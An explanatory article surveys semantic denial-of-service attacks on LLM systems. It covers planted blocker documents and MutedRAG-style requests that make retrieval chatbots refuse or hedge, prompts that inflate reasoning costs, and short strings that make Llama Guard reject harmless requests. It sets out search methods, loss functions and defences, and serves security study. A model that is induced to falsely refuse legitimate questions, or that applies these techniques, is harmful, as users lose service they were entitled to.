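# Semantic denial of service against LLM systems

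## What semantic denial of service is and how it differs from overloading a system

Semantic denial of service is an attack that stops an AI system from giving useful output through the meaning of what the system reads, without needing to exhaust the computers it runs on. An ordinary denial-of-service attack overloads a system, for example by sending a web server far more requests than it can handle, so that genuine visitors get an error page or nothing at all. In a semantic attack on a bank's help chatbot, the servers run normally and the chatbot answers every question within a second, but it always replies politely that it cannot help. Customers go without help in both cases, but only the overloaded server sets off an alarm.

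Security engineers usually classify harm to a computer system by which of three properties it damages. Confidentiality means that private information stays private, integrity means that data and behaviour stay as the owner intended, and availability means that the system works when its users need it. A chatbot that leaks a customer's address has lost confidentiality, and an email assistant that sends out a stranger's message has lost integrity. Semantic denial of service attacks availability by stopping the system from doing its work, and it can succeed without leaking information or causing a dangerous action.

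Researchers have produced the effect in question-answering tools that decline to answer after reading a planted document, safety filters that reject harmless requests, robots that halt at a fake spoken warning, and groups of agents that stall after a single message. The mechanisms differ a good deal, and understanding most of them requires some knowledge of how text gets into a language model and what can happen to it there.

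### What a model reads, and what can stop it

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the context, which is all the text the model reads before it responds: the operator's instructions, the user's question, earlier turns of the conversation, and any documents or tool results the software has added. The model receives all this as one sequence of text, which includes any labels showing where each part came from.

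That matters because outsiders can write some of what a model reads. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker never talks to the model but places attack text in content it reads on a user's behalf, such as a web page, an email or a code file. In a test on Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023, instructions on a web page affected the assistant even though human visitors could not see them. Attacks from 2026 on far newer agents still use the same route.

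Some systems bring in outside text by design. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the software searches a knowledge base for passages relevant to the question and adds the best few to a language model's context, and the model answers from them. Anyone who can add a document to the knowledge base can get text into the context if the search picks that document. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. The model proposes an action (open a page, run a command, send an email), the software carries it out, and the result goes into the context before the next step. One planted sentence can stay in the context for the rest of the job. In a multi-agent system, where several agents exchange messages to complete a task, one agent's output becomes another's input.

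An LLM system may also have guardrails, which are safety checks on what goes into a model or comes out of it. Developers train some guardrails into the model itself and run others as separate programs. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the separate guardrails for agents into fixed rules (keyword lists, permissions), trained classifiers that give a harm score, and full language models that read the agent's whole context, write an analysis, and return a verdict of allow or block.

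A refusal occurs when a model or guardrail declines a request. It is a false refusal if the system should have answered. Attackers have worked for years to get harmful requests past guardrails. A false refusal is the opposite error, and it is the useful one for an attacker who wants to shut a service down.

### A working definition on two axes

The name is young and researchers do not use it uniformly, so the definition here is a working one, meant for comparing cases, and it comes from no standard. Give a system the same set of ordinary requests twice, once with the attack present and once without. The run without the attack supplies the control baseline, which matters because AI systems fail and refuse fairly often with nobody attacking them. Then work out two ratios:

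*u* = useful outputs with the attack ÷ useful outputs without it

*c* = compute per request with the attack ÷ compute per request without it

Semantic denial of service sharply reduces an LLM system's useful outputs, meaning responses or actions that advance the task the user set, while resource use per request stays about the same. Suppose a support assistant resolves 80 of 100 test questions, but only 8 after someone plants a document, with the same computing time per question. Resource exhaustion, which denies service by using up compute, memory, bandwidth, quota or money, usually raises resource use per request well above normal, and it reduces useful outputs only if one of those resources runs out.

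The definition doesn't set a threshold for "sharply", and its second ratio doesn't exclude a plain flood of traffic, in which each request may use few resources and the damage comes from the number of requests. Such a flood still isn't semantic denial of service, because it doesn't depend on meaning and would work just as well if every request were gibberish.

### Where known attacks fall

Most published denial-of-service attacks against language models drive up the operator's computing costs by exploiting how the models run. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model processes a whole prompt in a single pass but needs another full pass for every token it writes, so the computation needed to generate a reply grows roughly in proportion to the reply's length. An attacker can therefore use a short prompt to trigger a very long reply, and the operator pays for the extra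 computation.

ThinkTrap finds such prompts without access to the model's internals. The search starts from a short list of numbers, converts it into a prompt, sends the prompt to the service and measures only the length of the reply. An optimiser then adjusts the numbers and tries again. On a private server with 16 accelerator chips, about five such prompts a minute raised response times by up to a hundredfold and cut throughput to as little as 1% of normal. Useful output collapses for everyone on the server at once because the hardware is at capacity.

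*OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that slows agents down but leaves their answers intact. An optimised string, placed in the agent's instructions or in something it reads, leads the agent to open a web page that the attacker controls. The page contains a laborious problem and an instruction to reason at length. That instruction stays in the agent's history, so it affects every later step. The attack software chooses between candidate pages by adding three equally weighted scores: how much extra reasoning the agent writes, whether it still completes the task correctly, and how consistent the effect is across runs. A shopping agent using GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, took 310 seconds per task under attack, up from 28, and wrote about nine times as many reasoning tokens. Its accuracy was 96.3% with the attack and 96.0% without it.

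So *u* stays at 1, though an answer that arrives too late may be worth nothing. The plain-language summary of *OTora* makes this argument about a shopping agent that needs several minutes to put an item in a cart. Whether a late answer counts as useful depends on the task.

Under the OTora threat model, an agent's early failure or refusal counts as a success for the defence, because the agent has stopped consuming compute. In semantic denial of service, the attacker is trying to cause that early refusal.

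The attack that Zhou and colleagues published in June 2026 is a mixed case. It targets guardrails that are themselves language models. Six earlier attack methods multiplied the length of such a guardrail's reasoning by at most 1.2, because the guardrail inspects a planted puzzle rather than trying to solve it. The new attack text imitates the form of the guardrail's own analysis, with risk categories, numbered sub-questions and demands to complete every item, and the guardrail works through them. Across eight models, this multiplied the length of the reasoning by 13 to 63.

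The attack described so far is resource exhaustion. But the agent cannot act until the check returns a verdict, so a sensible operator sets a time limit and decides what happens when a check exceeds it. Zhou and colleagues ran ten shopping tasks on a test website with hidden attack text and a limit of 30 seconds per check. When a timeout meant "block", the system blocked 34 of the agent's 55 actions. The agent receives an ordinary refusal in these cases, even though an overload caused it. When a timeout meant "allow", the agent submitted a payment that no check had reviewed.

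The attack also had a side effect that didn't depend on a timeout. In a coding agent that rates the risk of its own actions, text planted in project files led to medium and high risk ratings for legitimate work, while clean runs had produced no high ratings. Such ratings would stop work through their content alone, so this part of the attack is semantic.

All three studies report delays, so time can stand in for compute. Dividing the figures with the attack by the figures without it gives:

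| Attack | Time | Useful output |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, OTora, shopping agent | 11 | 1.0 |
| Li and colleagues, ThinkTrap, private server | up to 100 | as low as 0.01 (throughput) |
| Zhou and colleagues, no time limit | 28 | 0.8 |
| Zhou and colleagues, timeout means allow | 17 | 1.2 |
| Zhou and colleagues, timeout means block | 45 | 0.6 |
| Semantic denial of service, by definition | about 1 | well below 1 |

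The useful-output figures for the guardrail attack are less reliable than the count of blocked actions because they are based on so few tasks. The agent finished only five of the ten tasks on the clean site, so a ratio of 0.6 means it finished two fewer, and 1.2 means it finished one more.

*Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) describes a case close to the last row, in which short spoken warnings stopped simulated home robots. The robot's model writes one structured reply whether it carries on or stops, so the computation needed for each decision should hardly change.

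### Why the usual monitors stay quiet

Operators typically monitor a service's availability, response time, error rate and computing cost. Exhaustion attacks change at least one of these. Anyone who logs tokens per request could see a ninefold jump in reasoning. The OTora study discusses reasoning budgets and runtime monitors as defences, but finds that they don't fully stop the attack and work least well when the attacker keeps the slowdown modest.

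A refusal worsens none of the four figures. The server normally returns it with the same success code as any other reply, and because it is often shorter than the answer it replaces, response times and costs may fall. A dashboard could therefore show a service improving even when it has become useless to its users.

Hard limits don't stop semantic denial of service either. *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, a 2024 study, forced very long outputs from Llama 2 chat, a 2023 model whose replies averaged 128 tokens in the same tests without an attack. The study adds that a stricter cap on response length would have been the better implementation. A cap is a sound defense against endless output, but it doesn't prevent a two-sentence apology.

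Users can't detect the attack much more easily than operators watching dashboards can. Somebody can check a factual claim in a wrong answer, such as when a branch opens, but a typical refusal contains no such claim. The user is told only that the available information is insufficient or that the request might be unsafe, and in ordinary use such statements are often true. Developers train models to decline when the evidence is thin or the risk is high, so a run of false refusals looks like caution. To show that a refusal is false, one would have to know how the system would have responded without the planted text, and the user never sees that response.

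A refusal is in one respect less harmful than a wrong answer, because the person who gets it knows they have no answer and can ring the bank, while someone given a wrong figure stated confidently may act on it. This protection depends on somebody reading the output. It weakens when an agent works through a queue overnight, or when a filter is part of a longer process and nobody looks at its rejections.

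### How researchers and standards bodies classify it

The idea is older than the name. Greshake and colleagues listed attacks on availability among the threats from indirect prompt injection. One aim they described was to make a model "completely unusable to the user", for instance by preventing it from generating anything helpful. An attacker could do this without overloading the server.

Much of the later literature still took denial of service to mean resource exhaustion. *Large Language Model Adversarial Landscape Through the Lens of Attack Objectives* (2025), a survey, attributes loss of availability mainly to inputs that increase energy use and delay until the model times out. As late as August 2026, *Never Stop Speaking* (2026), a paper on models that converse in speech, describes endless output as the typical goal of a denial-of-service attack.

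Two published attacks use meaning only as a way to exhaust the system's resources, so neither counts as semantic denial of service on the two axes above. The attack in *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks against Large Language Models* (2024) uses only natural language. A single poisoned training example, costing less than a dollar, makes the model write without stopping whenever a trigger appears. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) uses the word "semantic" for tasks that look reasonable but require vastly more computation than they appear to.

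The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a broader category, availability violations, in its taxonomy of attacks on AI. According to Cisco, whose researchers helped write the current edition, the previous edition already grouped attacks on predictive AI by three aims, one of which was to break down availability. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists three kinds of availability violation for generative AI: data poisoning, prompt injection and indirect prompt injection. Its index lists attacks on energy use and delay only under predictive AI, the kind that classifies or forecasts. The NIST scheme therefore does not tie a chatbot's availability to its computing load, and it covers a planted document that stops a chatbot from answering. The index does not distinguish that document from one that makes the chatbot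 produce text for an hour, because its entries name only the attack technique and don't record how the output was lost. The list may change, since NIST's web page for the report carries a notice, dated June 2025, of an error on the index page that contains the availability entries.

Steinberg and Gal used the name in April 2026 and explicitly contrasted the attack with resource exhaustion. They compare its place among availability attacks to that of prompt injection among integrity attacks, because it targets the system's behaviour rather than its infrastructure. They present robots as one setting for the attack, so the term could also apply to attacks on chatbots, search tools and software agents.

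OWASP, a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, approaches the problem in terms of resource use. Its 2026 list for language-model applications moves "unbounded consumption" up from tenth place to sixth. SC Media describes the entry as covering applications that lack proper controls on the resources they use. The examples are agents that a poisoned source sends on endless follow-up searches, stolen keys that run up a bill, prompts that use up a model's reasoning allowance, and mass querying to copy a model. None of these examples involves losing useful output while resource use stays normal. Text that makes an agent stop would fit better under prompt injection, which Zhou and colleagues note that OWASP ranked first in its 2023 list, but that heading names a technique too, and it also covers theft and sabotage.

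In a demonstration by the security company Forcepoint, which SC Media also reported, a research assistant with no limits read a poisoned source and made 500 simulated tool calls, at a notional cost of $10. A second assistant had a call budget, a depth limit and a circuit breaker that ends the run when tasks multiply too fast. It made one call, which cost two cents. These defences against unbounded consumption limited the cost, but an assistant that stops after one call has presumably not done the research.

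## Documents that stop a retrieval system from answering

A single document planted in a knowledge base can be enough to stop a chatbot from answering a particular question, while the rest of the service works as before. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) named this attack jamming in *Machine Against the RAG* and called the planted text a blocker document. Their hypothetical attackers include a business owner who wants AI-written summaries to leave out some bad reviews, someone with a criminal record who wants questions about it to go unanswered, and an employee who wants the company's search tool to find no customer complaints. These attackers would prefer a refusal to a false answer, because a false answer might get them caught.

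### How a retrieval system chooses what the model reads

A RAG system has to pick a handful of texts out of millions. It usually does this with an embedding model, a program that turns a piece of text into a vector (a long list of numbers). Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The system computes a vector E(d) for every document d in advance. When a question Q arrives, the system computes E(Q) and scores each document:

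score(d) = sim(E(Q), E(d))

The k highest-scoring documents go into the language model's context along with the question. The function sim is usually the cosine of the angle between the two vectors or their dot product, which is that cosine multiplied by the lengths of both vectors.

Shafran and colleagues retrieved five documents per query in most of their tests. Their prompt told the model to answer only from those documents, and to reply that it didn't know if they held too little information. Operators write such instructions to keep a model from making things up, but the instructions also help an attacker. The model has already been told when to decline, so the blocker document only has to make the retrieved information look insufficient.

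The attacker can ask the system questions, read the replies, and add one document, which they can edit as often as they like. They can't see or change anyone else's documents, so four of the five retrieved documents are clean, and the blocker has to stop the system from answering despite them. The attacker doesn't know which embedding model, language model or value of k the system uses, but does need to know the exact wording of the victim's question. That is realistic when software sends fixed questions, for example to fill in a standard questionnaire, and less so when people type their own.

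### The two halves of a blocker

A blocker begins with text that gets it retrieved and ends with text that causes the refusal. For the first part, the attacker copies the question into the document so that the two closely match. The search retrieved more than 97% of the blockers made this way. It never retrieved a blocker for any of the other test questions, so an operator who spot-checks the system with different questions would find nothing wrong.

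The rest of the document is meant to make the system refuse for one of three reasons: the retrieved documents don't contain enough information, an answer might encourage harm, or an answer might be false or misleading. The researchers tried three ways of writing this part.

The simplest such document tells the model to disregard the other documents and reply with a refusal. This is indirect prompt injection, and it works only on a model that obeys commands in retrieved text. The attacker can also ask another language model (GPT-4-Turbo in these tests) for a passage of about 30 words that would lead a reader to that refusal. The passage usually contains no commands. It might claim that a hotel's ownership is complicated and often undisclosed.

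The method that the researchers contributed themselves is hill climbing, a search that makes small random changes and keeps the ones that help. It starts with 50 identical filler tokens and repeats four steps:

1. Choose one of the 50 positions at random.
2. Draw 32 random replacement tokens for that position, which gives 32 candidate documents.
3. Put each candidate into the knowledge base in turn, ask the target question, and record the reply.
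4. Turn the replies into vectors and keep the candidate whose reply comes closest to the target refusal, or keep the current document if no candidate does better.

The search ends after 1,000 rounds, or sooner if 100 rounds bring no change or the system returns an "I don't know" reply. The attacker needs only the text of the replies and a commercially available embedding model to compare them.

The finished document is the question followed by a jumble of word fragments. The fragments block an answer because of how the model interprets them, not because they overload anything. In a control test, random tokens of the same length blocked only 3–15% of questions.

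### What the search costs the attacker

The search took 160 rounds on average, and each round tries 32 new candidates, so one blocker takes about 5,120 queries. At 8 seconds a round for the 7-billion-parameter models, an average search takes about 21 minutes on the researchers' hardware.

Running the same search against someone else's live service means asking one question more than 5,000 times and editing one document before nearly every attempt. The pattern would be visible in a log of either the queries or the edits, and an ordinary limit on repeated queries would slow the search considerably. The edits may slow it more, because a candidate has no effect until the system re-indexes its documents. Hourly re-indexing would allow 24 candidates a day, so the search would take about seven months. With nightly re-indexing, it would take about 14 years. Shafran and colleagues assume frequent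 re-indexing and leave the case of attackers limited to few queries for future work.

An attacker could avoid all this by building a private copy of the target system and running the search there. The attacker would need either to know what to copy or to find a blocker document that still works on a different model.

### How often jamming worked

The main experiment used 100 questions from each of two public collections, Natural Questions (2.6 million Wikipedia texts) and MS-MARCO (8.8 million web texts). The researchers combined two embedding models with six open language models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, from the Llama, Vicuna and Mistral families. All six date from 2023 or 2024.

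The researchers counted a question as jammed only if the system answered it before the attack and not afterwards. This matters because even before the attack, the systems failed to answer between 7 and 51 of every 100 questions, depending on the combination. GPT-4-Turbo judged whether each reply answered the question, correctly or not, and agreed with human readers on more than 90% of the replies checked by hand.

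Optimised blockers jammed 28–73% of the answered questions. Rates for plain instructions ranged from below 10% to 90% and were highest when the refusal cited a lack of information. Passages from GPT-4-Turbo were the least effective, at 1–53%. At a rate of 73%, useful output on the targeted questions fell to 0.27 of normal, which is the ratio *u* from the working definition.

Not all of that effect came from the optimised text. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, a document containing only a copy of the question jammed 17–20% of a 50-question sample, compared with about 60% for an optimised blocker. The same document jammed none on the smaller Vicuna model. Planting three separately optimised blockers per question jammed 46% on Llama 2, compared with 66% for a single blocker, probably because each steered the reply differently.

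Blockers optimised for one model rarely worked on another. Among the six open models, transferred blockers jammed 0–19% of questions. With Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) as the target, the range was 1–16%, no better than planting the question on its own. On eight larger or proprietary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, transferred blockers jammed at most 13%. An attacker who runs the search on a private copy therefore needs to guess the language model correctly.

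The researchers also optimised blockers directly against three proprietary models. The blockers jammed three of ten questions on GPT-4o-mini, one of ten on GPT-4o and three of ten on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The researchers called their evidence on larger models inconclusive.

### Do safer models refuse more easily?

Shafran and colleagues claim that models with higher safety scores are more vulnerable to jamming. DecodingTrust, a benchmark that combines measures such as toxicity, privacy and robustness, ranked the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 as the most trustworthy of the models they could compare, and that model was the easiest to jam. Their explanation is that safety scores partly reward reluctance to answer, which is the behaviour a blocker exploits.

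The evidence for this is thin. The DecodingTrust comparison covers only three models, one of them represented by a fine-tuned relative. Two other benchmarks also ranked Llama 2 safest, but their rankings of the other models didn't match the order of vulnerability. A fourth sometimes ranked Llama 2 below the other models. Safety training also can't be the whole explanation, because blockers designed to elicit "not enough information" worked nearly as well on Llama 2 as those designed to elicit "this might be harmful". Llama 2 was also the model that a copy of the question alone could jam. The narrower conclusion, that a good safety score is no evidence that a model resists jamming, is better supported because none of these benchmarks measures that resistance.

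### Defences against a blocker

A filter can look for text that a language model finds improbable. Perplexity measures this. For a text of n tokens it is

ppl(x) = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₀ … xᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that the model gives each token after the ones before it. Ordinary prose has low perplexity and a jumble has high perplexity. Clean documents averaged about 16 in the jamming study and optimised blockers about 291. (The study prints the filter's ROC AUC, a score on which 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, as 0.05 while calling the filter effective. That makes sense if the calculation treated clean documents as the ones to find, in which case the score is equivalent to 0.95.) The weakness is that the filter catches only jumbles. Plain instructions and passages from another model read like normal text, and an attacker could add a penalty for unnatural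 wording to the search.

Rewording the user's question before the search also worked well against optimised blockers. The system still retrieved the blocker in most cases, but the jamming rate fell to 2–16%, so the part of the blocker that causes refusal depends heavily on the question's exact wording. Rewording also lost the answers to 5–14% of questions, though it gained answers to 6–10%. In one case the rewording model translated a question about the festival of Holi into Hindi, and Llama 2 took it to be about Passover. An attacker could optimise against several wordings at once, with several times the effort. Rewording the documents instead brought jamming below 10%, but an operator would have to rewrite every text in the knowledge base and accept any errors this introduced.

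Retrieving more documents makes a blocker document less effective. When the number retrieved rose from 5 to 10, the attack's success rate fell from 66% to 51% on Llama 2 and from 39% to 26% on Vicuna. The improvement is modest, and ten documents could exceed the context window of these older models.

The last defence was to train the model to ignore commands in retrieved text. The researchers tested two such methods on 20 questions, so one question changes a result by five percentage points. StruQ trains a model to give the right reply even when the data contains an injected command. On two of the three models, it cut the success rate of plain instructions from 40–70% to 10–25%. But optimised blockers, which contain no commands, succeeded more often against StruQ than against an undefended model in eight of nine comparisons. SecAlign trains the model both to give the right reply and to avoid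 the undesired one. It reduced the success rate of optimised blockers to 5–20% and that of instructions to at most 10%. SecAlign's creators warn that the model may also start to ignore legitimate instructions.

### MutedRAG: making the model refuse a request that nobody made

Finding a blocker takes a lot of work because the attacker has to discover what makes a given model give up. Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Hoist with His Own Petard*, avoid this search by using requests that nearly every model refuses. Their attack, MutedRAG, plants a short request for dangerous help, wrapped in phrases that present it as the user's real question. The model's safety training leads it to refuse the planted request, so a user who asked about a film or a football club gets an apology instead of an answer.

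This attacker never queries the target system and can't read the knowledge base. If they know nothing about the embedding model, they put a copy of the target question in front of the planted request, as in jamming, and need one text for each question. If they have the embedding model, one text can cover several questions. They group similar questions, start from the central question of each group, and adjust its wording so that the text scores highly for the whole group. They also score the text for naturalness to keep it readable.

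Suo and colleagues tested far more questions than the jamming study, between 2,995 and 6,070 on each of three datasets, and also left out those that the clean system couldn't answer. With one text per question, MutedRAG blocked 65–97% of the questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several texts. It blocked about 25–69% on Natural Questions and 25–65% on MS-MARCO. All eight models were from 2024 or earlier. With GPT-4 on HotpotQA, MutedRAG blocked 79% of questions, while text that merely argued for a refusal blocked 1.6%.

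The claim that one text can silence many questions needs a closer look. Dividing the number of target questions by the number of planted texts, and multiplying by the success rate on GPT-4, gives:

| Dataset | Target questions per text (embedding model known) | Success | Questions blocked per text | Blocked per text (embedding model unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 5.4 | 79% | 4.3 | 0.8 |
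| Natural Questions | 2.0 | 30% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| MS-MARCO | 2.4 | 19% | 0.5 | 0.2 |

HotpotQA was the only dataset on which one text blocked several questions on average. Retrieval often limited the attack. On MS-MARCO, the shared texts reached the context for only about 43% of the target questions. HotpotQA may also have been an easy target. The researchers had removed the 43% of its questions that the clean system failed on, and that failure rate suggests that the supporting evidence was often weak.

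The two attacks also respond differently to defences. Rewording the question did not reduce MutedRAG's success rate on HotpotQA, which went from 95% to 97% with GPT-3.5. Retrieving more documents made the attack slightly more successful, and a filter for duplicate texts failed because each planted text was unique. A perplexity filter could detect the planted texts. Suo and colleagues attribute this to the abrupt transition between the copied question and the planted request.

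MutedRAG works only on a model that both mistakes a line in a retrieved document for the user's question and refuses to answer it. Training a model to tell the user's words apart from retrieved text prevents the mistake.

### Phantom and BadRAG: refusing a whole topic

Jamming and MutedRAG work only if the attacker knows the questions in advance. Phantom and BadRAG, two attacks from 2024, are designed to block every question that contains a chosen trigger, such as a company's name. The attacker optimises a document so that its vector is close to the vectors of questions with the trigger and far from those of other questions. To do this, the attacker needs the embedding model's internal parameters. Phantom's document directly instructs the model to refuse, while BadRAG's relies on the model's safety training, for example by declaring the retrieved material private.

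Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, re-ran both attacks with GPT-4o-mini and found that success depended on how the system compares vectors. With cosine similarity, Phantom blocked no questions on any dataset and BadRAG blocked at most 35%. With the dot product, Phantom blocked 97% on three datasets and BadRAG 72–81%. An attacker can raise a document's dot product score by making its vector longer, but cosine similarity ignores length. Cosine similarity therefore gives some protection against these two attacks, though an attacker who expected it could presumably optimise for the angle alone.

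### How newer systems fare

The same benchmark tested the three jamming methods on ten models from 2024 and early 2025. On Natural Questions, instructions succeeded in 57–84% of cases, text from another model in 51–87%, and optimised blockers in 29–64%. Those figures look worse than the original ones for much stronger models, but the attack was stronger too. The benchmark scores retrieval with the F1 measure, which for M planted texts and x of them among the five retrieved works out as

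F1 = 2x / (5 + M)

With a single planted text, this score can't exceed 2/6, or 0.33. The benchmark reports scores of up to 1.00, which is possible only when five planted texts fill the whole context. In the original attack, the context held one blocker and four clean documents.

When Zhang and colleagues added five correct texts for each target question, the success rate of the jamming methods fell sharply, to between 0% and 13%. With 30 texts, it fell to 5% or less. Each added text began with a copy of the question, the same technique the attacker uses to get documents retrieved. An operator could add such texts for frequent questions but not for unforeseen ones.

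Their results for defences on Natural Questions, with GPT-4o-mini, partly contradict the earlier study:

| Defence | Instruction | Text from another model | Optimised blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 87% | 59% |
| Perplexity filter | 85% | 88% | 63% |
| Rewording the question | 88% | 97% | 55% |
| InstructRAG | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| AstuteRAG | 8% | 1% | 0% |
| TrustRAG | 1% | 1% | 0% |

The perplexity filter had separated blockers from 250 clean texts well, but it did not help here. Zhang and colleagues explain that texts in a large knowledge base come from such varied sources that no threshold works reliably. A filter that wrongly removed 1% of the Natural Questions collection would discard about 27,000 clean documents.

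The three successful defences all draw on what the model learned in training. InstructRAG has the model judge whether the retrieved texts are useful and answer from its own knowledge if they aren't. AstuteRAG has the model write down what it knows first and merge that with the documents. TrustRAG groups the retrieved texts, discards suspicious ones, and lets the model use its own knowledge to supply missing information. With RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each document separately, the attack instructions still worked in 53% of cases.

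With the successful defences, 73–82% of answers to the jammed questions were correct, compared with 99% in a system that wasn't attacked. These figures probably overstate the defences' effectiveness, because the questions concern public facts that appear many times in a large model's training data. A bank's chatbot can't rely on its training data for a particular branch's opening hours. TrustRAG also often discarded all five retrieved texts when all of them were clean.

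Other defences don't address jamming. *RAGuard* (2026), a defence against poisoned documents, excludes jamming from its scope and describes it as flooding a collection with irrelevant texts. That description doesn't fit a blocker, which is a single text that the search ranks as extremely relevant.

For more recent models, the best evidence comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, who ran the older attacks on nine models before and after a filter for prompt injection. Four of the results on Natural Questions were:

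| Model | Jamming | Jamming, filtered | MutedRAG | MutedRAG, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 64% | 6% | 75% | 12% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 25% | 8% | 15% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 28% | 6% | 11% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 22% | 5% | 6% | 0% |

MutedRAG has nearly stopped working on GPT-5.2, which is consistent with the model no longer treating a planted request as the user's. Jamming has weakened less and still blocks about one question in five when the documents are unfiltered. The filter prevents most of this blocking as well, even though optimised blockers contain no instructions and Shafran and colleagues expected such defences to affect them less. This reduction does not account for how many clean documents the filter also rejects, which would be a serious drawback if the number is high.

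Li and colleagues then built TabooRAG, an attack that uses neither jumbled text nor commands. The attacker sets up a small retrieval system and has a language model write a document describing invented risks around the subject of the question. For a harmless question about who somebody is, the document might describe a court order that protects the person's identity. The attacker tests each draft on this system, and the writing model revises it until it ranks highly in the search results and makes the system refuse to answer. The attacker then plants the document in the real target, which they have not queried before.

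The method relies on different companies training their models to refuse in much the same categories, such as physical harm, social bias and legal compliance, so a reason that makes one model refuse will often make another refuse too. This overcomes the main limitation of the original attack, in which a string of fragments tuned to one model seldom affects another. An ordinary sentence about a court order has the same meaning for every model. After filtering, TabooRAG had the highest success rate across the nine models and three datasets, 67.3% above the average of the best rival in each setting. That gain is relative, so if a rival blocked 30% of questions, TabooRAG would block about 50%.

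Even an unexplained refusal may make an operator suspicious if enough users report it. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called DEJA that avoids refusals. The planted document leads the model to write a fluent reply that discusses the subject and mentions conflicting sources but never commits to an answer. A language model writes candidate passages for the document, and a scoring step rates the target system's replies by whether they resolve the question, how specific they are and how much new information they contain. The attack keeps passages whose replies score close to a chosen low level of usefulness, then combines and rewrites them.

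DEJA produced such non-answers in more than 79% of cases and kept open refusals below 15%. Most of the tests used Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, so the rate is weak evidence about current models, although the documents also worked on some proprietary models. A monitor that counts refusals would record nearly all of these replies as answers. To find the planted document, an operator would have to check whether each reply was useful, or remove the retrieved documents one at a time and see whether the answer came back.

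## Safety filters made to reject harmless requests

MutedRAG plants a request that the answering model refuses. An attacker can instead get a separate safety filter to reject a harmless request before it reaches the model. In one such attack, described in 2024, researchers added about 30 characters of text to ordinary requests and got Llama Guard 3, Meta's publicly available filter, to reject more than 97% of them.

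### Two errors and one threshold

A safety filter can let a dangerous request through (a false negative) or block a harmless one (a false positive). Most attack research concerns jailbreaking, in which people word their own dangerous requests to get past the filter. False positives become a security problem when an attacker can add text to someone else's request, because the added text can cause the filter to block it. Otherwise, developers can reasonably treat false positives as an annoyance, since nobody wants their own harmless request blocked.

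Many filters give each request a score and block it if the score reaches a threshold. Llama Guard writes the word "safe" or "unsafe" instead, but it chooses between them by probability, so the principle is much the same. Suppose a filter scores requests from 0 to 100, and its operator is choosing between two thresholds. These figures are invented:

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Rise needed to block a harmless request scoring 20 | Drop needed to pass a harmful request scoring 90 |
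|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 80 of 100 | 10 of 1,000 | 50 points | 20 points |
| 50 | 92 of 100 | 40 of 1,000 | 30 points | 40 points |

The lower threshold catches more harmful requests and makes jailbreaking harder, but it also brings every harmless request 20 points closer to rejection. The last two columns add up to 70 in both rows because the two requests' scores are 70 points apart, and moving the threshold only changes how that gap is divided. To make both attacks harder, the operator needs a filter that scores harmful and harmless requests further apart.

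Points on such a scale don't measure effort, though. If a few characters can add 60 points, neither threshold offers much protection.

### How the attack text is found

The attacker in the 2024 study adds a short text to something the user's software sends with every request, usually a prompt template, which is saved wording with a gap for the question. The attacker can't see or choose what the user asks. If the user asks for help with a maths problem, for example, the software puts the question into the template, and the filter rejects the combined text.

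The main version of the search needs the filter's internal parameters, which anyone can download for an open filter such as Llama Guard. It starts from an openly harmful request that the filter already blocks, and gradually makes it shorter and less recognisable. In each round, the search swaps some tokens for others that should make an "unsafe" verdict more likely, and deletes some that seem to contribute little. It tries the results on a dozen harmless requests, discards any text that blocks too few of them, and keeps the text with the lowest value of

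loss = *E* + 0.0001 × length² + 0.1 × similarity

Here *E* measures how far the filter is from calling the sample requests unsafe, length is the number of characters, and similarity measures how close the text's meaning is to that of the original harmful request. Because the length is squared, long texts add much more to the loss. Against Llama Guard 3, an older general-purpose search produced texts averaging roughly 179 characters, a length that adds 3.2 to the loss. The new search's texts averaged roughly 40 characters, which adds only 0.16.

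The researchers could also restrict the vocabulary to English words, or ban a list of toxic words as well. After 50 rounds, the search produces a fragment that means little to a person but that the filter still associates with harm. A second version of the search, which doesn't need the filter's internal parameters, changes words at random and counts how many sample requests the filter rejects.

### How often the filters rejected harmless requests

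The test requests were general questions, programming tasks, and problems in maths, logic and reading comprehension. The researchers used 80% of them for the search and kept the rest for measuring success. They attacked three generations of Llama Guard, along with Vicuna 7B, a 2023 chat model that refuses through its own training. The table gives the share of harmless requests rejected, with the average length of the added text in characters:

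| Target | At the end, any wording | At the end, toxic words banned | Random position, toxic words banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96% (42) | 81% (55) | 39% (53) |
| Llama Guard 2 | 97% (35) | 98% (55) | 65% (77) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99% (40) | 98% (49) | 82% (57) |
| Vicuna 7B | 100% (28) | 98% (35) | 89% (33) |

Newer versions of Llama Guard were easier to attack. Averaged over the study's seven settings, attacks succeeded 76% of the time against the first version, 90% against the second and 93% against the third. The researchers conclude that developers have paid too little attention to false alarms. Training a filter to react to ever subtler signs of harm may also make it react to fragments of harmful text.

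The attack worked better on short requests, where the added text makes up more of the filter's input. General questions were usually under 300 characters, while logic and programming tasks were often over 1,000.

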